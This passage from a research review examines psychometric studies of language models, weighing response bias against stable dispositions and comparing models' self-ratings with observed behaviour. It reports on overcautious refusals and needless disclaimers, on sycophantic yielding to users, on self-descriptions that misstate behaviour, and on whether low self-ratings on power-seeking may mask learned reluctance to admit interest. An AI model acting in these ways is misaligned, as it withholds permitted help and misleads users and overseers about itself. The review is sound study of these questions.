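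Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for what distinguishes models' default answers, without assuming it would be a human trait. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, emotion, thinking style and values. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, based on how the models' own answers grouped together, and ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component captured 47.1% of the variance and the second captured 12.0%.

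Models at one end of this component readily claim feelings and bodily sensations. To check this interpretation, Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical human. The models then disagreed less on many items, and a score built from those items correlated at .86 with the component. The models therefore have fairly similar ideas of how a person would answer, but they differ in how much of it they will claim for themselves.

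Three psychology students also rated the items without seeing the models' answers. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component (a standardised coefficient of .23), while socially desirable items showed a stronger, negative relationship (−.41). Items correlated with the component in both directions, so a general preference for high numbers can't fully explain it.

Plisiecki and colleagues also tried to predict each item's link to the component from word embeddings, but the correlation was only .26, or about 7% of the variance. This is weaker evidence against the word-meaning reading than it may seem. The students' ratings also describe what the items mean, and they explained 22%, so meaning evidently matters more than the embeddings captured. The test also didn't check whether items with similar meanings get similar answers, which is the word-meaning reading's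 main prediction.

A follow-up, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), split the component in two. One scale measures claims to a pleasant inner life, such as warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. The other measures claims that developers might consider unsafe, such as claims of distress, personal flaws and an ambition to gain power.

In 62 of 67 pairs of models, the version trained as an assistant scored higher on the pleasant scale than the version without that training, and the average rise was .20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had almost no average effect on the unsafe claims, but among trained models the larger ones made fewer of them (the correlation with size was −.42). Before this training, size had little relation to the unsafe claims (a correlation of .11).

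The models that made the fewest unsafe claims endorsed the distress items at .19 when answering as themselves and at .47 when simulating a person. The models that made the most such claims barely changed, from .54 to .58. The first group could describe distress but didn't attribute it to themselves.

I think this is strong evidence that training shapes self-descriptions, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are wrong. The training that makes a model call itself warm may also make it warmer with users, which would make the description accurate. The unsafe claims are harder to interpret, because nobody knows what a true answer about a model's distress would be. For an item about gaining power, researchers could at least check whether a model seeks power when it has the chance. Until they do, a low self-rating on power could reflect either a lack of interest or a learned reluctance to express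 interest.

### The missing human structure

Researchers can recover much of the structure of human answers from item wording alone, so models that answered purely by item meaning should often show the same dimensions as humans. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" are near opposites, so a model that chose one answer arbitrarily and kept the rest consistent with it would agree with only one of them. Word meaning and dispositions therefore both predict a negative correlation between forward and reversed items, but Meyer and colleagues found a positive one.

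Supporters of the word-meaning reading could reply that models respond to an item's topic and neglect its direction. Some embeddings also have trouble distinguishing opposites. A model with this problem would give similar answers to items that affirm composure and items that deny it. But the biases that Meyer and colleagues found were most stable within a whole inventory, across items on very different topics. A general preference for one end of the scale explains this better than confusion about composure does.

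The merged traits in the 244-model study also differ from the structure that embeddings produce, which usually contains several distinguishable dimensions. The humour pattern in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker, 2025), which used a 32-item questionnaire, differs from that structure too. In people, the questionnaire's items form four groups: humour that builds friendships, humour for coping with stress, humour at other people's expense and humour at one's own expense.

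Münker had six open models answer the questionnaire 1,000 times each, treated each model's runs as respondents, and compared the resulting correlations with those from 1,071 people. Similarity between the model and human patterns averaged .03, where 1 is a perfect match, while random samples of 100 people matched one another at about .82. No model reproduced the four groups.

This is weak evidence about dispositions. A model with a stable sense of humour would have the same one in all 1,000 runs, so the runs would differ only by random sampling. Correlations across those runs couldn't show how its humour differs from other models'.

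However, the result bears on one version of the word-meaning reading, in which a model answers one item arbitrarily and then gives a matching answer to the next item with a similar meaning. Münker showed the models their five previous questions and answers. The questionnaire cycles through the four kinds of humour, so a model could always see its answer to an earlier item of the same kind. If the models had matched their answers in this way, the four groups should have appeared in the correlations across runs. The groups didn't appear, although the closest match to the human pattern fell from .16 to .01 when Münker removed the earlier answers.

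Models can reproduce the structure of human responses when they are given a character to play, as Rozen and colleagues found with values. Without a character, their answers on a given topic vary much less, and response bias makes up more of the remaining variation.

The missing structure is therefore good evidence that word meaning is not the main source of differences between models' default self-ratings. It is much weaker evidence against word meaning in studies that give models roles, as GPLA mostly does.

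### Stable profiles

The natural reply is that models with stable, distinctive profiles can't be answering by mere habit. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine commercial models seven questionnaires on personality, morality and social attitudes. Each model completed the set five times in English and five times in Chinese. A classifier trained on the answers from four of the runs identified which model had produced the fifth about 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. When trained on one language and tested on the other, it was right up to 78% of the time.

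The models also differed in their failures to answer. Shao and colleagues asked an item up to five times if a model refused or gave an unusable reply, but 13.3% of the items still had no valid answer. The rate ranged from 1.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The pattern of missing answers alone was enough to identify the model 67–78% of the time.

These results rule out random noise as the main explanation, but response habits could still produce them. Meyer and colleagues found that response biases are themselves stable within a model. A classifier could identify a model by its tendency to answer 4, or by the questions it declines, as easily as by its values. The nine models also shared a flattering profile, with high scores on fairness and conscientiousness and low scores on dominance and sadism. Shao and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models, and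 say that researchers still need to establish when such profiles predict behaviour outside the questionnaire.

The stability also depends on how the questions are asked. Shao and colleagues asked each one in a separate request, so earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, asked the questions one after another in the same conversation and found that changing their order could shift the scores considerably. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on a five-point scale. People use models in conversations, so a profile that is stable only when each question is asked separately is less useful.

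The best evidence for stable differences comes from the two scales in the follow-up by Plisiecki and colleagues. The team wrote three versions of each scale that shared no sentences, and models' scores on different versions correlated at .84. Scores from the same items correlated at .93 over eight months. Only four of the 24 items on each scale are reversed, so response bias could still inflate these figures. But a general preference for high numbers should raise scores on both scales, and the correlation between them was only .27. Unless bias masked a negative correlation between them, the scales probably measure mostly something other than bias, though that may still be a learned way of talking about oneself.

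Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, found stable differences without asking models about themselves at all. Ten models rated over 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how emotionally arousing, how concrete or how closely related to morality each word is. Kriegmair and Wulff split each rating into the part that all the models share, a constant bias for each model, that model's particular reaction to the word, and noise:

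$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $i$ is the word, $j$ the model and $k$ the repetition, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The particular reactions, $\iota_{ij}$, accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, and the best predictor of a model's reactions on one property was its own reactions on the others. Models therefore differ in ways that a constant bias can't explain. But these are differences in how models interpret words. A model that associates "duty" with morality more strongly than other models may not be more dutiful, so these differences are compatible with the word-meaning reading.

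### Items that suit models badly

Another reply is that the questionnaires are at fault. An item such as "I like to go to parties" makes little sense for a model, and a respondent may well answer such an item out of habit. Meyer and colleagues accept that stable profiles might appear with instruments designed for models. Zierahn and colleagues found that Big Five items could describe models adequately only after adaptation.

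Better items don't seem to be enough, though. Tosato and colleagues rewrote two personality questionnaires for models, changing "Is depressed, blue", for example, to "Focuses on negative aspects". Answers to the new items varied about as much as answers to the old ones. In their follow-up, Plisiecki and colleagues replaced the language of experience with functional wording such as "I process", and items about a pleasant inner life stopped correlating with each other. This suggests that the scale measures willingness to claim experiences, and that adapting the items would remove what it measures.

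These questionnaires may cover the wrong things. Models might have stable tendencies to hedge, refuse or correct users, and none of the questionnaires measures these well. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against reading human traits into models' answers than against models having dispositions.

### Lists of value words

Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk inventories but no value inventories, so their 81–90% is not a finding about values. Response bias is still a concern for values, because people and developers regard nearly all value words as good and lists of them rarely contain reversed items. It is hard to say what the reverse of "wisdom" would be, and few researchers would ask a model how much it values cruelty. Judged by the personality results, this is the worst case, since nothing in such a list distinguishes holding a value from response bias.

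The example with four words, where similar words correlated at .8 and the others at .1, shows what bias would do. Now add to all four ratings a bias that differs between respondents and has the same variance as the ratings themselves. The correlations become

$$\frac{.8 + 1}{2} = .9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{.1 + 1}{2} = .55$$

and the eigenvalues change from 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 3.0, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The first component now captures 75% of the variance. A researcher who follows the common rule of keeping only eigenvalues above 1 would report a single dimension, perhaps calling it "moral commitment", on which every word loads at about .87.

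A uniform bias tends to merge dimensions, and it can't explain why "fair" is grouped with "just" rather than "bold". If a study of ratings reports several clear value dimensions, something other than uniform bias must have separated them.

The usual correction, subtracting each respondent's average rating, removes a uniform bias completely. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) applies it to the ten Schwartz values. But the correction also makes some values look opposed, as it did with embeddings. In the four-word example, "fair" and "bold" correlate at .1 before any bias but at −.8 after the subtraction, so a researcher would conclude that justice and daring conflict. This distortion shrinks as the list gets longer and more varied. Ye and colleagues applied the correction to 17 models' questionnaire answers and it didn't restore Schwartz's circle, so uniform bias can't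 have been the only problem there.

Researchers can also make models choose between values. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 12 models rank 140 moral statements from highest to lowest priority and then sorted the rankings into nine columns of fixed size. Eight statements have to go in the bottom column, so a tendency to give high ratings can't affect the results. However, a model can still put the most presentable statements first, and the results varied noticeably with the wording of the prompt.

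To reduce the tendency to choose answers that look good, Okada and colleagues paired personality statements that were almost equally desirable and asked which was more accurate. The instruction to make a good impression then had a significant effect in only 4 of 45 comparisons, down from all 45 with separate ratings. The scores matched the assigned profiles somewhat less well, partly because 30 pairs provide fewer answers than 60 separate ratings. A list of value words could use the same design, pairing "fair" with "kind" rather than with "bold".

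ValueLex and GPLA are less exposed to scale bias, because neither has models answer on a scale, where they could favour one end. Self-presentation could still affect ValueLex, because its data come from asking models directly for their values.

For studies that do use ratings, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale for half the items, a simple remedy they haven't yet tried. A model would rate "fair" on a scale where 7 means most important and "just" on one where 1 means most important. A model that values both should give "fair" a high number and "just" a low one, while a model with a habit of answering 6 would give both a 6.

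## Whether models' self-descriptions match their behaviour when models are compared

Even a model with no response bias could describe itself wrongly. If value dimensions reflect dispositions, models that rate themselves higher on a dimension should behave differently from models that rate themselves lower. Testing this requires a measure of behaviour separate from the questionnaire. GPLA's success at predicting safety doesn't show whether self-ratings predict behaviour, because its value scores came from models' replies to requests. The two largest comparisons of self-descriptions with behaviour cover traits and habits, while smaller ones cover stated values.

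### A questionnaire about what chatbots do

Most earlier comparisons used questionnaires written for people. When scores on these questionnaires fail to predict behaviour, the models may be describing themselves inaccurately, or the questions may concern traits on which models hardly differ. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried to rule out the second explanation by writing items about things chatbots are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or agreeing with whatever the user thinks.

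For each of 12 such tendencies, Contreras wrote 20 statements to rate and five short scenarios, making 300 items. A typical statement is "I add safety warnings or disclaimers to responses that may not need them." About half the statements are reversed. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

Factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, and Contreras kept the 100 statements that loaded clearly on one of them:

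- **Responsiveness:** adapting to what the user needs and engaging beyond the literal question.
- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- **Guardedness:** treating ambiguous requests as risky and preferring to refuse.
- **Boldness:** giving original, confident and opinionated answers.
- **Verbosity:** adding preambles, caveats and offers of further help.

The scales are highly reliable by the usual standards. Alphas range from .93 to .97, the first 15 runs and the last 15 give almost the same factors (congruence of at least .957), and models' scores from the two halves correlate at .965 or more. But both halves come from the same 25 models, so these figures mainly show that each model answers consistently across runs. The factors also stayed much the same when Contreras left out each developer's models in turn, except that Verbosity changed a lot without OpenAI's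 four models. As with GPLA, the confirmatory fit was poor (a CFI of .53).

The 60 scenario items asked each model which of four replies it would be most likely to give. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the matching statements about the same habits (average correlation −.07), so the two kinds of self-description disagreed even before either was compared with behaviour.

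### Self-ratings against observed replies

To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 requests, four for each factor, written in the casual style of real users. In one, the user plans to boil an expensive steak, in another the user wants to know how many litter boxes two cats need, and in a third the user is writing a thriller in which the hero gets a fake driving licence. Contreras collected five replies to each request from each model, 2,500 in total.

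A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, giving 906 sets of ratings, a median of 37 per model. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored all the replies except those from their own developer's models. People and judges used the same five statements, one for each factor. The table shows how the scores correlate across the 25 models. Its last column gives the highest correlation with people's ratings that a perfectly accurate self-rating could be expected to reach.

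| Factor | Self-ratings and people | Self-ratings and judge models | People and judge models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .68 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .55 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .78 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .70 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .56 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | .65 |

People and judge models broadly agreed on how the models' behaviour differed, with an average correlation of .51. The models' self-descriptions were almost unrelated to what people observed, with an average correlation of .09 (95% interval −.07 to .18).

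Counting features of the text gave much the same result, so the human raters don't fully explain the weak match. Self-rated Verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words a model wrote and at .26 with its disclaimers. The strongest correlation was with offers of further help, at .35. Self-rated Responsiveness correlated at .09 with the use of headings, bullet points and similar formatting.

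### The reliability ceiling

Noise in the human ratings lowers every correlation with them, so a low figure could simply mean that the raters were unreliable. Contreras estimated the noise by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and checking how similarly the halves ranked the models. Adjusted for the smaller number of ratings in each half, the reliability was between .31 and .62. If self-ratings have reliability $r_{xx}$ and people's ratings have reliability $r_{yy}$, the highest correlation to expect is

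$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

The ceiling for Guardedness is √(.975 × .62), or .78. Across the five factors, the ceilings range from .55 to .78 and average about .65. If self-descriptions matched behaviour perfectly, the average correlation should have been near .65, but it was .09.

The ceiling also helps show which weaker links the study could have missed. A true correlation of .5 between self-rated and actual Guardedness would appear as about .5 × .78, or .39. With 25 models, an observed correlation typically differs from its true value by about .2, so the observed −.14 would be surprising if the true correlation were .5 but not if it were .2. The Deference result rules out less because its ceiling is lower and every model scored between 1 and 2 on the five-point scale, which left little difference between models to detect. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation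 of .40 would take about 50 models, and several of the 25 are related models from one developer, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

Both halves of the ratings come from replies to the same 20 requests, so the ceiling accounts for disagreement among raters but not for the choice of requests. The models' ranking on requests about steak and litter boxes could be perfectly reliable and still differ from their ranking on requests about tax advice or programming.

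### Guardedness and Verbosity

Contreras considers Guardedness the most informative failure because observers agreed about it most. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation for this factor, but the correlation disappeared when Contreras corrected an error in scoring reversed statements.

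The failure may be partly due to a mismatch between the two measures. Most of the questionnaire items that load most strongly on this factor concern caution about misuse and readiness to refuse. The raters judged whether "the AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked" for all 20 requests, including one for a funny name for an accounting department's kickball team. A lazy answer to that request would hold back without being cautious. Models that people rated as more guarded used fewer typical refusal phrases (a correlation of −.42), which fits this explanation, although Contreras attributes the result to the list of phrases and discards the measure.

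On the four requests meant to invite caution, models' self-ratings of Guardedness correlated with people's ratings at +.35. This is only weak evidence, because the interval runs from −.05 to .62 and the result isn't significant after correcting for testing five factors. But we would expect a positive correlation here if self-ratings partly reflected how cautious models are and most of the requests gave them no occasion to show it. A few hundred mildly risky requests would test this much better.

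The verbosity result, by contrast, looks stronger than it is because one model contributes most of the correlation. The correlation of .40 is 71% of its ceiling, and the link was positive for 13 of the 20 requests. But GPT-5.4 Nano described itself as 3.7 standard deviations less wordy than average, and people also rated it the least wordy of the 25 models. The standardised scores that Contreras published for each model give a correlation of about .35 between self-ratings and people's ratings, which falls to about .11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. The result is therefore weak evidence that models in general can report their own wordiness.

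In a rough check using the same published scores, the strongest correlations between the self-rated dimensions weaken or reverse when people do the rating. Responsiveness and Boldness correlate at −.63 in the self-ratings but at about +.49 in people's ratings. This change of sign could be a halo effect, because raters who liked a reply may have scored it higher on both. Deference and Guardedness correlate at −.64 in the self-ratings and at about −.22 in people's ratings.

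### Agreement between self-ratings and model judges

Responsiveness is the only factor on which the judge models clearly agreed with the models' self-ratings. The correlation with self-ratings was .53 for the judge models and .18 for people who rated a sample of the same replies.

A shared idea of good assistance could produce this pattern. Developers train models on similar text and towards similar standards of helpfulness. A model that has absorbed these standards may describe itself in their terms and also write replies that other models rate as helpful, while people judge by different standards. Self-ratings and judges' ratings would then correlate because both draw on a common language for talking about assistants, which is close to the word-meaning reading. Contreras tested whether simple features of the text could explain the correlation, but it rose to .67 after controlling for length,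 formatting and exclamation marks.

Noise could explain much of the gap, though. Suppose that a single quality drives all three scores, and that it correlates at $a$ with self-ratings, $b$ with judges' ratings and $c$ with people's ratings. The correlation between self-ratings and people's ratings is then $ac$, and

$$ac \;\geq\; (ab)(bc)$$

because $b^2$ can't exceed 1. On this account the correlation with people should be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. So even if judges and people were responding to exactly the same quality, the correlation could fall from .53 to .31 merely because people's ratings are noisier. Only the further drop to .18 needs another explanation, and with 25 models it is well within chance. A direct test of .53 against .18 gives a p-value of .042, which wouldn't survive correction for the five factors. Shared language remains a plausible hypothesis with little support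 so far.

The judge models' Verbosity ratings correlated at .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings, so the judges were close to measuring length. Anyone who uses a judge model to validate self-ratings, or to label values as GPLA does, should check a sample of its labels against people's.

### Turning questionnaire statements into dilemmas

A defender of self-ratings can fairly object that Contreras's questionnaire and requests are only loosely connected. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) connected the two much more closely in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. The team, mostly at Google, began with 260 statements from published questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 that could be rewritten as advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset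 with them became a recommendation to do so.

A language model then wrote 16 dilemmas for each statement, with one option that follows the statement's advice and one that goes against it. Three people checked every dilemma, and the team kept the 2,262 for which all three agreed that the options tested the statement. When the team secretly paired 100 dilemmas with the wrong statements, the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%, which shows that the checkers were paying attention. Ten people then chose the better option in each dilemma.

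Each of 25 models answered every dilemma 20 times in its own words, and Gemini 3 Flash recorded which option each answer recommended. The models also rated their agreement with the statements on a seven-point scale. To compare these ratings with the recommendations, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only the dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people chose the same option. When one option is plainly better, a model may recommend it whatever its general leanings.

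All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. Within each trait, a model's self-rating often did not predict how its behaviour ranked against that of the other models, and the relationship was even weaker when the team included all the dilemmas.

The impulsiveness result is striking but is weaker evidence than the rankings. Someone can sincerely reject acting without thinking as a general rule and still favour the quicker option in dilemmas designed to make both options reasonable. The midpoint of a rating scale also isn't equivalent to a 50% rate of recommendation. The rankings avoid these problems, but Taubenfeld and colleagues present them only as plots, without correlation coefficients, so readers can't tell whether the link is closer to Contreras's .09 or to, say, .3. They call self-reports poor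 predictors of behaviour. *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026), a shorter account for Google's research site, is more cautious. It mentions "potential limitations" of self-reports and leaves the wider debate open.

The prompt also required the models to answer in at most two sentences and recommend exactly one option, because otherwise most of them hedged. Hedging may be their more typical disposition, and a model that rates itself as unimpulsive could be describing that tendency.

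### Stated values and choices

Two studies test values rather than traits, by comparing the values that models state with the choices they make.

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values from Schwartz's work in each of 132 settings, which combine 12 countries with 11 topics such as health or religion. In a separate task, the models then chose between two actions for each value and setting, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The models' stated agreement or disagreement conflicted with their choice of action in 14–19% of the 7,392 cases.

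That sounds like good agreement, but models endorse most values in both tasks, so many matches are automatic. Shen and colleagues therefore focus on the values that a model rejects and report F1, which is 1 when statement and choice reject exactly the same values. If $b$ is the number of cases in which both reject the value and $m$ is the number of conflicts,

$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{2b + m}$$

GPT-4o-mini did best at .56 and GPT-3.5 Turbo worst at .18, while random answers would score about .3. Shen and colleagues describe the gap as substantial, but the figures for GPT-4o-mini imply a respectable correlation of roughly .5 between its statements and choices across all the cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo's low score seems to reflect response bias more than a failure to act on its values, because in 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts it rejected the value and then picked the action expressing it.

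The actions are also rather close to self-descriptions, because they are first-person sentences, such as one in which the speaker decides which doctor the family will visit. Choosing the sentence that fits a value tests whether a model's statements are consistent with each other, and knowing what the words mean would by itself help the model do well.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used more realistic choices and also tested people. They gave ten models and 47 Americans a standard 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, followed by dilemmas from a pool of 3,000 that users had posted on Reddit. Each dilemma offered four courses of action, each representing a different value. The share of choices that went to each value gave a second profile, which correlated with the questionnaire profile at .32 for the models and .41 for the people. A correlation across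 ten values is very imprecise, so these figures are no evidence that models are less consistent than people.

The models' choices were almost identical. Choice profiles correlated at .99 or more for every pair of models, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −.79 to .98. Gemini 2.5 Pro's questionnaire profile was an outlier, with an average correlation of .70 with the other models' profiles, but its choices were like theirs. This is slight evidence that differences in stated values needn't show up in choices.

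The near-perfect agreement is probably due as much to the options as to the models. In one dilemma, a mother is upset that her son's father is introducing the boy to a new girlfriend without consulting her. Proposing a meeting to revisit their agreement is better advice than reminding him of the family's traditions, whatever values one holds. The average choices of models and people also correlated at .99, as one would expect if both mostly picked the most sensible option.

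These two studies show less than their titles suggest. In both, a model's stated values correlate with its choices, at perhaps .3 to .5. But both calculate the correlation across values within each profile, as GPLA's consistency test did, so it can arise even if the models' self-descriptions don't reflect how the models differ from one another. Neither study shows that a model that rates benevolence higher than other models do also acts more benevolently.

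### The best defence of the dispositional view

Defenders can point out that self-descriptions also predict people's behaviour imperfectly. Huang and colleagues found only .41 for people. The closest human parallel to Contreras's design is older personality research, in which people's self-ratings correlated at .25 to .62 with the average ratings of their peers. Contreras's average of .09 is well below that range, but those peers knew the people they rated, whereas Contreras's raters between them saw only 7 to 19 replies from each model. Strangers who had read so little of a person's writing might also agree poorly with that person's self-ratings.

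The narrowness of the behaviour is a better argument. Suppose that a disposition accounts for only 5% of the differences between models in how they handle any single request, and that the rest is peculiar to that request. The average over $n$ requests then correlates with the disposition at

$$\sqrt{\frac{.05\,n}{1 + .05\,(n-1)}}$$

If 5% of the variance in responses to single requests came from stable differences between models, a perfectly accurate self-rating would correlate with average behaviour at .42 over four requests, .72 over 20 and .96 over 200. The 5% is invented, but the example shows how an accurate self-rating could look mediocre when behaviour is measured with few requests. Contreras had only four requests aimed at each factor, and no long conversations or tasks that models carry out on their own. This explanation applies much less to Taubenfeld and colleagues, who had hundreds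 of dilemmas for each trait, each tied to a statement that the model had rated. A published correlation from that study would be more informative than another small experiment.

Models may also be too similar for a fair test. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, the survey answers of advanced models cluster tightly at the edge of the range found among about 95,000 people. The Google team found similar uniformity in advice. When it pooled one answer each from ten models of different families, on average at least 83% recommended the same option even where people were evenly split, while coin tosses would give about 62%. A narrow range lowers correlations. If $r$ is the correlation in a varied population and $u$ is the spread of self-ratings among the tested models as a fraction of the spread in that population, the correlation to expect is

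$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With half the spread, a correlation of .5 falls to .28, and a sample of 25 models would often fail to detect it.

This could well explain weak results for values. It explains less of Contreras's results, because the models in that study differed enough for people and judge models to agree about them on most factors. And if existing models differ too little for self-ratings to predict their behaviour, the ratings don't help anyone choose between those models, even if they would predict behaviour in a more varied population.

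A more modest version of the dispositional view fits the evidence better. Models seem to have stable tendencies. In the Google study, the same model usually gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time on dilemmas that split people evenly, and Contreras's two sets of observers largely agreed about which models were guarded, bold or wordy. But comparisons between models don't support the further claim that a model's self-ratings reflect those tendencies. Self-ratings could still be useful if they changed when a model's own behaviour changed, but testing that requires following one model through the change.

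## Whether self-description and behaviour move together within one model

Researchers working with a single model can change how it describes itself and see whether its behaviour follows, or change its behaviour and see whether its self-description follows. Only the second is a direct test of self-knowledge. If an intervention changes the self-description but not the behaviour, the model's self-descriptions may still be accurate under normal conditions. But if the behaviour changes and the self-description stays the same, the self-description can't be used to measure that behaviour.

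Most of these experiments concern traits or single behaviours, and few concern values.

### Changing the description with a persona

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and pursuing goals. The models also did four tasks adapted from psychology:

- To measure risk-taking, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
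- To measure implicit bias, it matches good and bad words to two social groups, such as typically White and typically Black names.
- To measure honesty, it answers factual questions and rates its confidence twice. An honest model's confidence matches its accuracy and doesn't drift.
- To measure sycophancy, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again alongside a user's opposing opinion. A sycophantic model switches sides.

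Han and colleagues tested whether each model's trait scores were related to its behaviour in the same direction as in people. They ran each model through all the tests 27 times, varying the system prompts and sampling settings. Only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, where chance would give 50%. Qwen3 235B reached 82% and was the only model clearly better than chance.

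This design could hardly have detected a disposition, though, because it compared repeated runs of the same model, as Münker's humour study did, and a stable trait would barely vary between runs. The expected directions also came from people, so a model could describe its agreeableness correctly and still stick to its view of a moral dilemma.

In the persona experiment, Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable or self-regulated, then tested how well the models' scores predicted whether a persona was present. In one comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the agreeable persona was present by about 52, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. The self-regulation persona likewise raised self-rated self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

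The persona therefore changed the description far more than the behaviour. This is a reason for caution about value-anchoring prompts, because the structure they produce may exist only in what models say. It doesn't show that a model's ordinary self-description is wrong.

### Asking about one specific behaviour

Broad traits may be the wrong thing to ask about, since even in people they rarely correlate above .20 with a specific behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the Big Five with questions based on Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior (1991).

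According to this theory, the most direct psychological cause of a behaviour is the intention to do it. Intention depends on the person's attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel (the "subjective norm"), and how much control they think they have over it. The questions specify the action, its target, the context and the time. A Big Five item might ask whether respondents see themselves as cautious, while the matching item here asks whether they intend to flip cards carefully in this card game. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about .47.

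Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models versions of the same four tasks. For each task, they wrote questions about two policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains in the card game. Each model answered under 27 combinations of settings for each policy, which gave about 54 observations per task. They then correlated each model's answers with how closely its behaviour fitted the policy.

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between a model's answers and its behaviour averaged .40 across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking, the three tasks where models can plausibly control their behaviour. For the Big Five, the highest correlation with any trait was only .06 or .07 in each of these tasks. The table shows the type of question that best predicted behaviour in each task, which was attitude for honesty and intention for the other two. The last two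 columns show how closely a model's answers in one set-up matched its answers in the other, and the same for its behaviour.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of answers | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

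The comparison with the Big Five isn't quite fair. The specific questions name two different policies, so the answers can vary with the policy, whereas the Big Five questions stay the same in every run. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this and say that being specific is the advantage they wanted to test. But the Big Five result therefore has the same weakness as the 2025 study. Across the 11 models, those that rated themselves as more neurotic did take fewer risks, so the trait scores may still carry some information about behaviour.

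Using two policies also makes the correlations look more informative than they are. Suppose a model always rates "judge independently" at 6 and "defer when uncertain" at 3, and its behaviour always fits the first policy fully and the second by half. Ratings and behaviour would correlate perfectly across its 54 observations, even though every run is identical and the data contain only one real comparison.

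Kocielnik and colleagues checked for this by pairing runs with the same settings and testing whether larger differences between the two ratings went with larger differences in behaviour. The correlation rose from .22 to .46 for risk-taking but fell from .47 to −.02 for sycophancy, so the sycophancy result seems to come from the contrast between the policies. The check doesn't work for honesty, because the two honesty policies (keeping confidence accurate and keeping it stable) aren't opposites.

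### Common cause or priming

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model's answers and behaviour might match. Something stable in the model might shape both, which they call common-cause coupling. The other possibility is priming, where the questionnaire influences the behaviour because it is still in the conversation. For example, a model's earlier answer endorsing independent judgement might affect how it responds when a user disagrees with it.

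A simple equation shows why separating the conversations helps. Let $D$ be a stable tendency, $S$ the self-rating and $B$ the behaviour, with $D$ and $S$ scaled to variance 1:

$$S = aD + e_S \qquad B = bD + cS + e_B$$

If the errors are independent, the covariance between $S$ and $B$ is $ab + c$, where $ab$ comes from the common cause and $c$ from priming. In separate conversations the model can't see its self-description, so $c$ is zero and the covariance is $ab$. If we treat the correlations as rough estimates of these covariances, priming contributes about .54 for sycophancy and the common cause contributes nothing. For honesty, priming contributes about .14 and the common cause about .53. The priming term also includes any effect of reading the question, since models tend to adopt a policy they have been asked to evaluate.

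A match between self-description and behaviour supports a disposition only if the two have a common cause. If a model is instead following a questionnaire answer that is still in the conversation, a different answer would have led to different behaviour. This happened with sycophancy. Several models almost never gave in to the user after answering the questionnaire, but they gave in 75–100% of the time in a new conversation. Anyone who tested them only in the same conversation as the questionnaire would have concluded that they were independent and self-aware.

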